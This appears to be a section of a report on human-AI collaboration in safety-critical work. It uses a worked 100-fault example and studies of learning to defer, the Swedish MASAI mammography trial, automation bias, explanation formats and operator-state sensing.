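An operator could perform better with an AI than alone (augmentation), yet the plant could do better still with the AI alone. Law or ethics may require a person anyway, but anyone who claims that collaboration performs better than full automation has to show complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI together outperform the better of the two.

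### A hundred faults

Suppose an operator and a diagnostic program each judge the same 100 faults:

| Who is right? | Faults |
|---|---|
| Both | 70 |
| Only the program | 15 |
| Only the operator | 10 |
| Neither | 5 |

Alone, the program gets 85 right and the operator 80. Now let the operator see the program's diagnosis and make the final decision. Assume that the pair gets the 70 right and the 5 wrong. The result then depends on the 25 faults that only one of them diagnoses correctly. If the operator follows the program in a share r of the 15 and overrides it in a share q of the 10, the pair's score is:

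70 + 15r + 10q

Suppose the operator alone would get 80 cases right and the program alone 85, and that 70 of these are the same cases. Assume the pair gets those 70 right and misses every case that both would miss alone. Its score then depends on r, the share it gets right of the 15 cases only the program would get right, and q, the share it gets right of the 10 cases only the operator would get right. With r = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the pair gets 70 + 12 + 5 = 87 right and beats the program. With r = 0.7 and q = 0.3, it gets 70 + 10.5 + 3 = 83.5, which is better than the operator but worse than the program. A study without a program-only group would report this second result as a success.

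To beat the program, the pair needs 15r + 10q > 15, which rearranges to:

10q > 15(1 − r)

The left side is the number of faults the operator gets right by overriding a wrong diagnosis, and the right side is the number they get wrong by overriding a correct one. This means q / (1 − r) has to exceed 1.5, so the operator must be more than one and a half times as likely to override the program when it is wrong as when it is right. The operator who scored 87 overrode it in 50% of the cases where it was wrong and 20% of those where it was right, a ratio of 2.5. The one who scored 83.5 overrode it 30% of the time in both, which is no better than overriding at random. Overriding at random in a share s of cases gives a score of 85 − 5s, so it can only lower the program's score.

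Complementarity therefore requires the operator and the program to make different errors. If the operator were right only when the program was also right, the operator could never correct the program's errors, and 85 would be the ceiling. This can easily happen when both rely on the same faulty gauge. The operator also needs some way to tell which of them is right about the fault at hand, such as a second gauge or the knowledge that someone serviced the valve yesterday. A general opinion of the program's reliability doesn't help, because it is the same for every fault.

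A better program is harder for the pair to outperform. Suppose an upgrade raises the program's score to 95 while the operator stays at 80, with both right on 78 faults, only the program on 17, only the operator on 2 and neither on 3. With the same habits as before (r = 0.8 and q = 0.5), the pair gets 78 + 13.6 + 1 = 92.6. The operator used to add two points to the program's score but now lowers it by 2.4. The required ratio has risen from 1.5 to 8.5. A plant that has shown its operators improve on the program would have to test this again after every upgrade.

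The calculation gives the pair no chance of solving the five faults that neither can solve alone, though talking a problem through sometimes makes that possible. It also counts all errors equally. If one of the operator's rescues prevents an implosion and the spoiled cases only cause needless switches to the backup, 83.5 could be a better result than 85. Vaccaro and colleagues recognise this and recommend measures that weight errors by the severity of their consequences.

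### What the experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, each comparing performance on one measure. The researchers expressed each effect size as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

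| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks only | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, AI helped people, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. This loss appeared in decision tasks, in which participants chose from set options or gave a number. Results were significantly better in creation tasks, such as writing a text, but there were only 34 effect sizes for these, and their average could well be zero. During a fault, the operator at the tank mostly does decision tasks.

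It also mattered who was better alone. Where the person was, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both results with the same interface, the same source of participants and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

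Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and people who favour their own judgement pull the pair's score towards their own, which lowers it a lot when they are worse than the AI. But favouring their own judgement cannot explain the bird result, where the pair did better than either the person or the AI alone. Those participants must have had some idea of when the AI was wrong.

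The finding complicates the case for collaborative intelligence. A plant has most reason to buy a diagnostic program when the program is better than its operators, but in those cases leaving the final decision to a human tended to lose some of the program's advantage.

Results vary widely around the averages. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 of 315 comparisons favoured the pair over the better of the two. Few of the tasks resemble safety-critical control. Images account for 164 of the effect sizes, text for 96, mixed data for 78, numbers for 24 and video for 8, and there is no category for running a process that changes while the person thinks. Crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, were the participants for 164 of the effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, which would exclude any plant that no operator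 could run without automatic control. Their average effect of −0.23 is therefore weak evidence about control rooms, though it is better evidence against assuming that adding a person to a good AI must improve it.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier review for generative AI, combining 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People working with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but again fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to g = −0.20.

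Only 171 of those effect sizes, from 54 experiments, could be used for the stricter comparison. The other 91% came from studies that never scored the AI alone. AI agents also searched for and selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage. A second AI, from a different company, agreed with 83% of the decisions about which full papers to include. These are reasons to doubt the precise estimates, but hardly their direction, since the earlier review found the same pattern using conventional methods.

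Both reviews point to dividing the work as a possible remedy. By 2024, only three experiments had given the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In one, physical therapists corrected particular features of an AI's analysis of a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. These assessments were right 93% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI alone and 75% for the therapists. In another, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the results were worse than when people wrote their own. Three experiments were too few to support a conclusion, but by 2026 there were enough for Vaccaro and colleagues to find that division of labour went with better results on both comparisons. They caution that the link may not be causal. Researchers who divide a task carefully may also choose more suitable tasks.

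### Letting the model choose who decides

In the example of the 100 faults, the operator decides whom to believe. Learning to defer gives that choice to the machine. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a model with two parts: a classifier, which gives an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or a human expert should answer. For a case x, the ideal rule is to defer if:

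P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(classifier's best answer is right | x)

Suppose the program assigns a 70% probability to its diagnosis that the nitrogen valve has failed, and operators have been right about 80% of similar faults. The program passes the diagnosis to an operator. If the probability were 90%, the program would make the diagnosis itself. It would also do so at 55% if operators had been right about only half of similar faults, because an operator would probably do worse.

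To train such a model, engineers need a set of cases with both the correct answer and the expert's answer. Training penalises the classifier's mistakes on the cases the system keeps and the expert's mistakes on the cases it passes on. Because the classifier is trained together with the rejector, which decides which cases to pass on, it can specialise in the cases the expert handles less well. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases, one of which the expert classifies perfectly. A simple classifier trained on all the cases would fit neither group well, but one trained with the rejector can ignore the expert's group and fit the other.

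The arithmetic is the same as before, except that r is now the share of the 15 faults that the program keeps and q the share of the 10 that it passes on. Dividing the work this way can outperform both the person and the AI. In the third of the divided-labour experiments in the 2024 review, Hemmer and colleagues had a model divide images between itself and a person. Together they got 84% right, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for the person alone.

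The weak point is the estimate of how often the expert is right, which comes from past performance. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If the operator's accuracy at the tank drops from 80% to 65% during a shift, a program with 70% confidence will keep handing over faults it should now handle itself.

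Mou and colleagues' remedy is a rejector that considers when a case arrives and whether the expert's recent answers were right. On an image-labelling task with simulated experts modelled on the accuracy curves of three real annotators, it raised the system's accuracy by between 0.9 and 3.3 percentage points over a standard rejector. Nearly all of that gain remained when the rejector got no feedback on the expert's answers, because it had mostly learned the usual pattern of decline in advance. That helps when an operator tires over an ordinary shift, but much less when the operator is unwell that day. In a test on chest X-rays, the researchers exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gains there are a poor guide to how large the benefit would be in practice.

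Learning from the operator's results also has a limitation, because the system gets those results only for cases it passes on. Once it stops deferring to a tired operator, it has no data to show that they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. In a plant, that would mean giving a real fault to someone the system predicts will get it wrong, so a simulator would be a better place to do it.

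An operator may also be unavailable. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a method on experts whose availability changes and whose accuracy drifts between perfect and random. These conditions are closer to those in a control room, where ten hard faults can occur at once, too many for an operator who could handle any one of them alone.

### People behave differently when a machine defers to them

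Simulations of deferral usually reuse answers people gave without AI, assuming they would answer the same way after the AI hands them a case. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. Each clinician judged nine patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have any combination of three causes, each with its own treatment. They judged the first three patients without AI. For the other six, half of the clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. For the rest, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced the predictions the researchers knew to be wrong and a few correct ones.

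The results below are for the conditions on which the AI was wrong or deferred:

| | No AI | All predictions shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians seem to have taken a deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had ticked a box to confirm that it meant nothing about whether the patient did. The overall drop from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was significant. That rise was concentrated among clinicians who had not used such tools before, although the study was too small to test this difference properly.

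The test also favoured deferral, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, whereas a real system would let some wrong predictions through. Bondi, Koster and colleagues had already found in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), using wildlife-conservation data, that what people are told about a deferral affects their accuracy. So an engineer cannot calculate q from how operators perform without the AI. If a program at the tank reports on the pump and the heater but defers on the nitrogen supply, the operator may check the nitrogen last.

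### Breast-cancer screening in Sweden

The best evidence that a division of labour can work in practice comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial of 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 in Sweden's national screening programme. In standard screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercial program first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

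The rule explains most of the reduction in workload. If about a tenth of the mammograms scored 10, the average number of readings would fall from 2 to 1.1. That is a 45% reduction, close to the reported 44%.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening compared with standard screening |
|---|---|
| Reading workload | 44% lower |
| Cancers found at screening | 29% more |
| False positives | No increase |
| Interval cancers | 12% fewer |
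| Interval cancers of more aggressive types (non-luminal A) | 27% fewer |
| Large interval cancers | 21% fewer |

AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports the workload and detection figures, but its headline reverses the finding on interval cancers. An interval cancer is one that screening missed and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. Kristina Lång, who led the study, told Lund University that these cancers are typically more aggressive and that their frequency is a central measure of how well a screening test works. They are a useful check on the 29% rise in detection, because a program that only found more harmless growths would raise detection without reducing the number of cancers missed.

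*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, which was almost the same size. Chance would typically separate two such counts by about 13 (the square root of 82 + 93), so, contrary to the headlines, the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The researchers designed it to test whether AI-supported screening was worse by more than a set margin, and it was not. The result is still impressive, because AI-supported screening found more cancers and missed no more, with little more than half the reading.

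The MASAI trial compared one or two radiologists working with an AI to two radiologists working without one. It had no group in which the AI worked alone, so its result does not prove complementarity. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the triage from that of the marks on the images, which may account for much of the extra detection.

The triage is also more cautious than learning to defer. A radiologist read every mammogram, so no woman's result depended on the program alone. The program decided only which mammograms got a second reading, and an inaccurate score could deprive a woman only of that reading. The radiologists kept practising on ordinary cases as well as difficult ones.

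### Why a control room is harder

A missed cancer can kill, but a mammogram does not change while a radiologist reads it. A radiologist who is unsure can look again or ask a colleague, and a woman with a suspicious image has further tests before anyone treats her. By contrast, the operator of the tank has about a quarter of an hour to respond, and the Uber car in Tempe alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before the impact.

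A deadline affects r and q. To override a program well, the operator has to check something, such as a second gauge. Without time for that, they can accept every diagnosis, which gives 85, the same as the program alone, or override on a hunch, which gives less. So if a fault develops faster than the operator can check it, the pair cannot beat this program, even when the operator knows enough to have corrected it with another five minutes.

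Each mammogram is also a separate case, so a mistake about one woman does not alter the next woman's image. A clinic can let difficult images wait until someone is free. In a process plant, however, a wrong valve setting changes the readings that follow, and during an alarm flood the operator faces the hard cases all at once.

Screening programmes also produce the data needed to estimate how often the person and the AI are right, because they read huge numbers of similar images and eventually learn from biopsies and later diagnoses which readings were wrong. By contrast, a particular serious fault may occur in a plant once in ten years, or never. Engineers can use a simulator to estimate how often the operator and the AI are right, but only for faults that somebody has thought to simulate.

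Some plant work does resemble screening. A slowly clogging nitrogen line, for example, shows up in the valve's records long before any alarm. A program could score every valve each night for unusual movement, with one engineer reviewing the low scores and two reviewing the high ones. The plant could then count the faults that appeared between reviews, as the Swedish trial counted interval cancers, to see whether this arrangement missed more faults than two engineers did without the program.

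## What should the AI show the operator, and when?

An operator who gets a diagnosis from a program still has to decide whether to follow it. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raising the operator's trust in the program does not ensure this, because it makes them follow more wrong advice as well as more correct advice.

The operator who scored 87 on the 100 faults got two more right than the program alone. If managers convince this operator that the program is excellent, the operator may start to accept all its answers. They would then get right the three faults on which they had wrongly overridden the program, but get wrong the five on which they had rightly overridden it, and their score would fall to 85, the same as the program's.

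Lowering operators' trust in the AI doesn't work either. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes some people who approve whatever a machine recommends and others who give up on an accurate system after seeing it fail once. A plant may have both on the same shift. Both need a way to tell whether the AI's advice is good for the fault in front of them.

### Following wrong advice

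Automation bias is the tendency to act on a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, despite conflicting evidence. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. With each mammogram, they also saw a category that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

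| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's advice was wrong. They averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher.

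The drop overstates the harm, because correct advice presumably raised the first figure. Nobody read the mammograms without advice, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging also reports, so the experiment can't show how much correct advice helped or how much wrong advice hurt. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated and that the figures do not carry over directly to practice. A real program should be wrong much less than 30% of the time, so radiologists would have fewer chances to be misled, but they may also be less ready for an error if they rarely see one.

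*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) later made the missing comparison. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The AI had left these cancers unmarked, without giving a false diagnosis, and the readers' eyes paused less often on those images.

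On 14 healthy mammograms that the AI wrongly marked as suspicious, the readers did better with the AI than without it, and their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI put three marks, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged the image without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores beside the marks may have reassured them. However, all the readers worked without AI first, so practice or memory could also have played a part. The researchers had also deliberately chosen many cases that the AI got wrong.

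Other studies disagree about how much experience protects people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as clear without false AI findings, but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as clear in both conditions. The study had only nine readers, so it is weak evidence that experts are immune. In a Milan study summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

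These experiments include an unusual number of errors because they were designed to study errors. With a more typical mix of cases, AI support made radiologists more accurate at reading mammograms (RSNA, 2025), and their reading time was about 30 seconds per case with or without it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). Willingness to follow the AI produces both the gain and the harm, so designers have to find a way to reduce the harm without losing the gain.

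*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Putting a second pressure gauge next to the recommendation at the tank might therefore help more than a warning not to trust the program too much.

### Four ways to present a diagnosis

Suppose the program thinks the tank's nitrogen valve has failed. Its designers could present this in four ways:

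| Design | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Recommendation with a confidence value | "Valve fault, 70%. Switch to the backup." |
| Recommendation with an explanation | The same advice, with the reason that the nitrogen flow has halved while the pump is still running |
| Evidence for and against | A valve fault and a sensor fault side by side, with the readings that support or contradict each, and no recommendation |
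| Operator's judgement first | A question about what has failed, with the program's diagnosis appearing after the operator answers |

A confidence value helps the operator decide which diagnoses to check. It has to be calibrated, meaning that diagnoses with a confidence of 70% are right 70% of the time. Suppose the program is 95% confident in its diagnoses of 60 of the 100 faults and 70% confident in the other 40. It gets 57 of the 60 and 28 of the 40 right, or 85 in total. Twelve of its 15 errors are among the 40 less certain diagnoses, so an operator who checks only those can catch most of the errors. Reading the number takes a second or two and adds almost nothing to the workload.

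Dratsch and colleagues proposed confidence values as a safeguard but did not test them. A program can also report high confidence when it is wrong, for instance when it relies on a false valve signal like the one at Milford Haven. A value that appears only beside a warning doesn't help the operator notice faults the program misses. The AI in Taib and colleagues' study displayed only scores of 10 and above, so when it missed a cancer, readers saw no score that might have made them suspicious. A program at the tank could display "no fault found, 80%" instead of a blank box.

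Explanations are meant to let the operator check the reasoning as well as the result. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several formats in a randomised experiment, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone and the others had advice from GPT-4, a language model. The advice was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

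| Format | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but hardly when it is compared with the plain diagnosis, since radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw the plain diagnosis. The reasoning group did better partly because they followed right advice more often. They also got better advice, because GPT-4 solved one more of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning.

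The advantage over the plain diagnosis remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It disappeared when they kept only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, though this also removed cases where the advice could have made a large difference. Step-by-step reasoning may well be the best of these formats, but the study is weak evidence that it helps people reject bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

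The reasoning averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the plain diagnosis. At 240 words a minute, it takes about 47 seconds to read instead of 16. An explanation is more likely to be worth the time if it points to something the operator can check. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 articles and found that developers need information about a model's inner workings, while end users need it about the model's results and behaviour. An operator at the tank can use "The flow meter reads 2 cubic metres an hour", while a chart of which inputs mattered most to a neural network is mainly useful to its developers.

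Evaluative AI shows the operator evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one. The operator cannot just click to accept an answer, and may notice that a reading contradicts the explanation they favoured. But this approach takes time and effort, since three possible faults and four readings give twelve comparisons.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the ranked list did poorly because a list of five named diagnoses looks complete, which discourages people from thinking of a sixth. Their list was not a fair test of evaluative AI, because a ranked list still amounts to a recommendation and theirs did not set out the evidence against each option. But a tank display could have the same problem, and adding a row for readings that none of the listed faults explain could reduce the risk.

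If operators give their judgement before seeing the program's answer, the answer can't influence it. This also keeps them in practice, which addresses Bainbridge's concern about operators losing their skills. Buçinca and colleagues tested a version of this in 2021, along with two other ways of making people think before accepting advice. As a group, the three designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The participants were online workers judging meals, so the result may not hold for trained operators.

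In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, saw the AI's output, and could then revise their answers. When they changed a rating, it was sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. So making a judgement before seeing the AI's output does not guarantee a careful judgement afterwards. This design also takes the most time, because the operator has to complete a diagnosis before getting any help.

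### Advice that copies the operator

People may also reject good advice because they would have solved the problem differently. Air traffic control is a good place to study this because several solutions may be equally safe. When two aircraft are on course to come too close, either one can turn to pass in front of or behind the other. "Strategic conformance" is researchers' term for the match between a machine's way of solving a problem and the person's own.

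Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014), in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, tested its effect on 16 experienced controllers. Westin's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), explains the method. The controllers first solved the same conflict four times in a simulator without realising it was repeated. Later they faced it again, with advice they believed came from a machine. The advice was actually a replay of either their own solution or a colleague's, which was different but also safe.

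Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', agreed with them more and responded to them faster. Yet they rejected their own solutions in 25% of cases, so even a machine that copied their solutions exactly would have been accepted only about 75% of the time.

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied what affects acceptance of automated advice among 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. They told the five experienced controllers that some advice came from a person and some from a machine. These controllers slightly preferred the human source in questionnaires, but their behaviour in the simulator did not show this preference. The trainees understood the advice better when the display was more informative. Whose solution they saw made little difference to their responses.

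Inconsistency is a more plausible explanation. Westin found that controllers usually stuck to a general approach, such as sending one aircraft behind the other, but varied the direction and size of the turn. A controller who rejects last week's solution may just prefer a different one today. But the comparison of sources included only five people, so the researchers could easily have missed a real bias against machines.

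The later MAHALO project used machine learning instead of replays. Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden for *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, and had usable data from 32. The advice matched the individual controller's preferences, matched the group's preferences, or ignored preferences and was optimised for safe separation with short detours. The type of advice affected how readily controllers accepted it. They responded better to the optimised advice when it aimed for a separation distance close to the one they preferred.

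Personalising the advice was hard because the 36 conflicts each controller solved beforehand were too little data to train a reliable personal model. The researchers instead had to construct the advice from patterns they found in each controller's solutions. Serious faults at a plant are much rarer than conflicts between aircraft, so a plant operator would provide even less data.

High acceptance is also a poor measure of appropriate reliance. In the replay experiments every solution was safe, so accepting one did no harm. Westin warns that personalised systems can raise acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform. A program that copied the tank operator's diagnoses perfectly would get the same 80 faults right and the same 20 wrong. The operator would readily agree with it, but there would be no complementarity because it could not correct any of the operator's mistakes.

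Personalised advice makes sense where several answers are equally good. If it is safe to slow the pump either before or after switching to the backup, the program can suggest the order the operator prefers. But its diagnosis should stay the same whoever is on shift.

### Designs for power grids, railways and air traffic

AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project, is working out how to present AI advice to the people who run large networks. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe uses they developed with companies such as the French grid operator RTE, the German and Swiss railways, and Portugal's air navigation service.

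| Network | How people work now | What the AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Engineers look for ways to relieve overloaded lines and test them in simulations | Recommend actions and learn from the engineers' feedback |
| Railway | Staff change trains' speeds, routes or platforms after a disruption | Reschedule trains automatically under supervision, or explore and check solutions jointly with staff |
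| Air traffic | Supervisors decide when to split or merge sections of airspace | Predict when a change is necessary, then recommend it or carry it out |

These uses call for different displays. A grid engineer planning for tomorrow's overload has time to compare options, while railway staff may have only minutes to respond to an accident.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) proposes four functions for the interface. It should explain the AI's advice, let operators explore the problem, require them to reflect or contribute, and show them patterns in their own decisions. The third function resembles asking for the operator's judgement first. The fourth could use the same kind of data as the conformance experiments for a better purpose. It would point out the habit to a controller who always turns aircraft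 to the right, whereas a personalised program would reinforce it.

Leyli-Abadi and colleagues illustrate this proposed framework by applying it to an existing one, which shows that it is flexible but not that operators make better decisions with it. *Toward a holistic framework for human-AI collaboration in safety-critical systems* (Bessa, Leyli-Abadi and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal further. JARVIS, another EU-funded project, also set out to build digital assistants for cockpits, control towers and airports, according to CORDIS.

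GridOptions is closer to everyday practice. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. It searches for a range of good but different solutions and presents the evidence for and against each. They argue that this draws on operators' expertise and makes them less likely to rely on the tool too much or too little. Its use in a control room is a good sign that the design is practical, but we could only establish that it helps operators reject more bad options by comparing their decisions with and without it.

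### Language-model assistants

A language model can present its advice in any of these forms and answer questions about it. Trials with doctors are relevant to control rooms because doctors, like operators, must infer a hidden cause from incomplete signs.

Access to a good model is not enough to make people use it well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. Those with access had a median score of 76% and spent 519 seconds per case, compared with 74% and 565 seconds for those without it. Neither difference was significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the model alone also did better than every group of radiologists.

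*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based assistant that made suggestions during a consultation, while the doctor was still gathering information. This resembles an unfolding fault more than a written case does, because a written case doesn't change while the doctor reads it. The study found signs of overreliance.

Language models also write fluently whether or not they are right. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that this makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested it directly. In a plant, engineers could require the assistant to link each claim to a live reading. An operator could then check a claim about flow against the flow meter in a few seconds, without judging how convincing the text sounds.

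### Advice has to leave time to check it

Mussi and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the latest moment at which an action can start and still take effect before the deadline. If the tank will fail at minute 15 and the backup supply needs three minutes to restore the pressure, the operator must decide by minute 12. If the operator also needs three minutes to read the advice and check it against another gauge, the advice must arrive by minute 9.

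Advice may also have more effect if it comes early. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnosis in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors got them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. This is a reason not to ask for the operator's own judgement first, since people who have settled on an answer may ignore a better one. A compromise for the tank would be to display the early warning and the relevant readings at once, give the operator two minutes to enter a diagnosis, and then display the program's diagnosis whether or not they have answered.

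Even a short delay matters during an alarm flood. At Milford Haven, about 20 new alarms would have arrived in the 47 seconds it takes to read one of GPT-4's step-by-step explanations. Following advice also takes up some of the attention the advice is meant to save, as the constantly changing settings may have done in the CISC experiment. AI marks may have slowed the mammography readers in a similar way. AuntMinnie reports that they took 25 seconds over images without marks and 34 seconds over those with four or more, though images with many marks may also have been harder to read.

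A display should therefore show much less during an alarm flood than during a quiet shift. It could give one action, the time left to take it and the single reading that would best confirm it, and change only when the action changes. Operators could press a button to see the full explanation. They would need to practise with this display in a simulator where the advice is sometimes wrong, because they have no time during a flood to learn when to doubt it.

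## Can the system judge the operator's state, and should it?

A display that switches to a simpler form whenever alarms exceed ten in ten minutes works the same way for every operator. Fifteen alarms might overwhelm someone at the end of a night shift but leave a rested colleague with capacity to spare. The alarm rate is no guide to the operator's state in a quiet hour, when an operator who has lost track of the plant may touch the controls as rarely as one who is watching it closely. If the system could estimate the operator's state as well as the plant's, it could shorten its advice, hold back minor alarms or call in a colleague before anyone made a mistake. Leva lists this "mutual monitoring" between people and AI among the field's challenges and opportunities.

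### What the signals measure

No sensor measures workload, fatigue or stress directly. Software has to infer them from signals that also change for other reasons.

| Signal | What it measures | Burden on the operator | Use outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG) | Electrical activity at the scalp | High: electrodes, usually in a cap | Movement disturbs the signal, and a model may fail on a new task |
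| Eye movements | Direction of gaze, blinks and pupil size | Moderate with special glasses, low with a camera | Practical with a camera, but pupils also react to light |
| Heart rate and skin conductance | Bodily arousal | Low: a watch or wristband | Cheap and simple, but heat and exertion raise both |
| Control-system logs | Alarms, settings, clicks and displays opened | None | Plants already collect the data, though often in a form that is hard to analyse |

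*Safety-critical systems in the automotive sector* (Albarrán Morillo, Jawla and colleagues, 2022) concludes that several signals together indicate stress more reliably than one alone. It also calls for workers to wear as few sensors as possible, so a plant has to balance reliability against comfort.

Physiological signals can also contradict what people report. In the control-room experiment, Abbas and colleagues found that participants who rated the AI as an additional workload tended to have lower skin conductance, which usually goes with a lighter load. A system using only data from the watch would have classified these people as coping well. They may have been coping well and merely disliked the AI, but the watch data cannot confirm this.

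EEG comes closest to the mental activity that researchers want to measure, and some results are encouraging. *Towards Practical Deployment*, a study of manual assembly, reports that a model classified workload correctly 92.2% of the time when it had data from the same person and 90.8% when it did not. A plant might therefore not need to train a new model for each worker.

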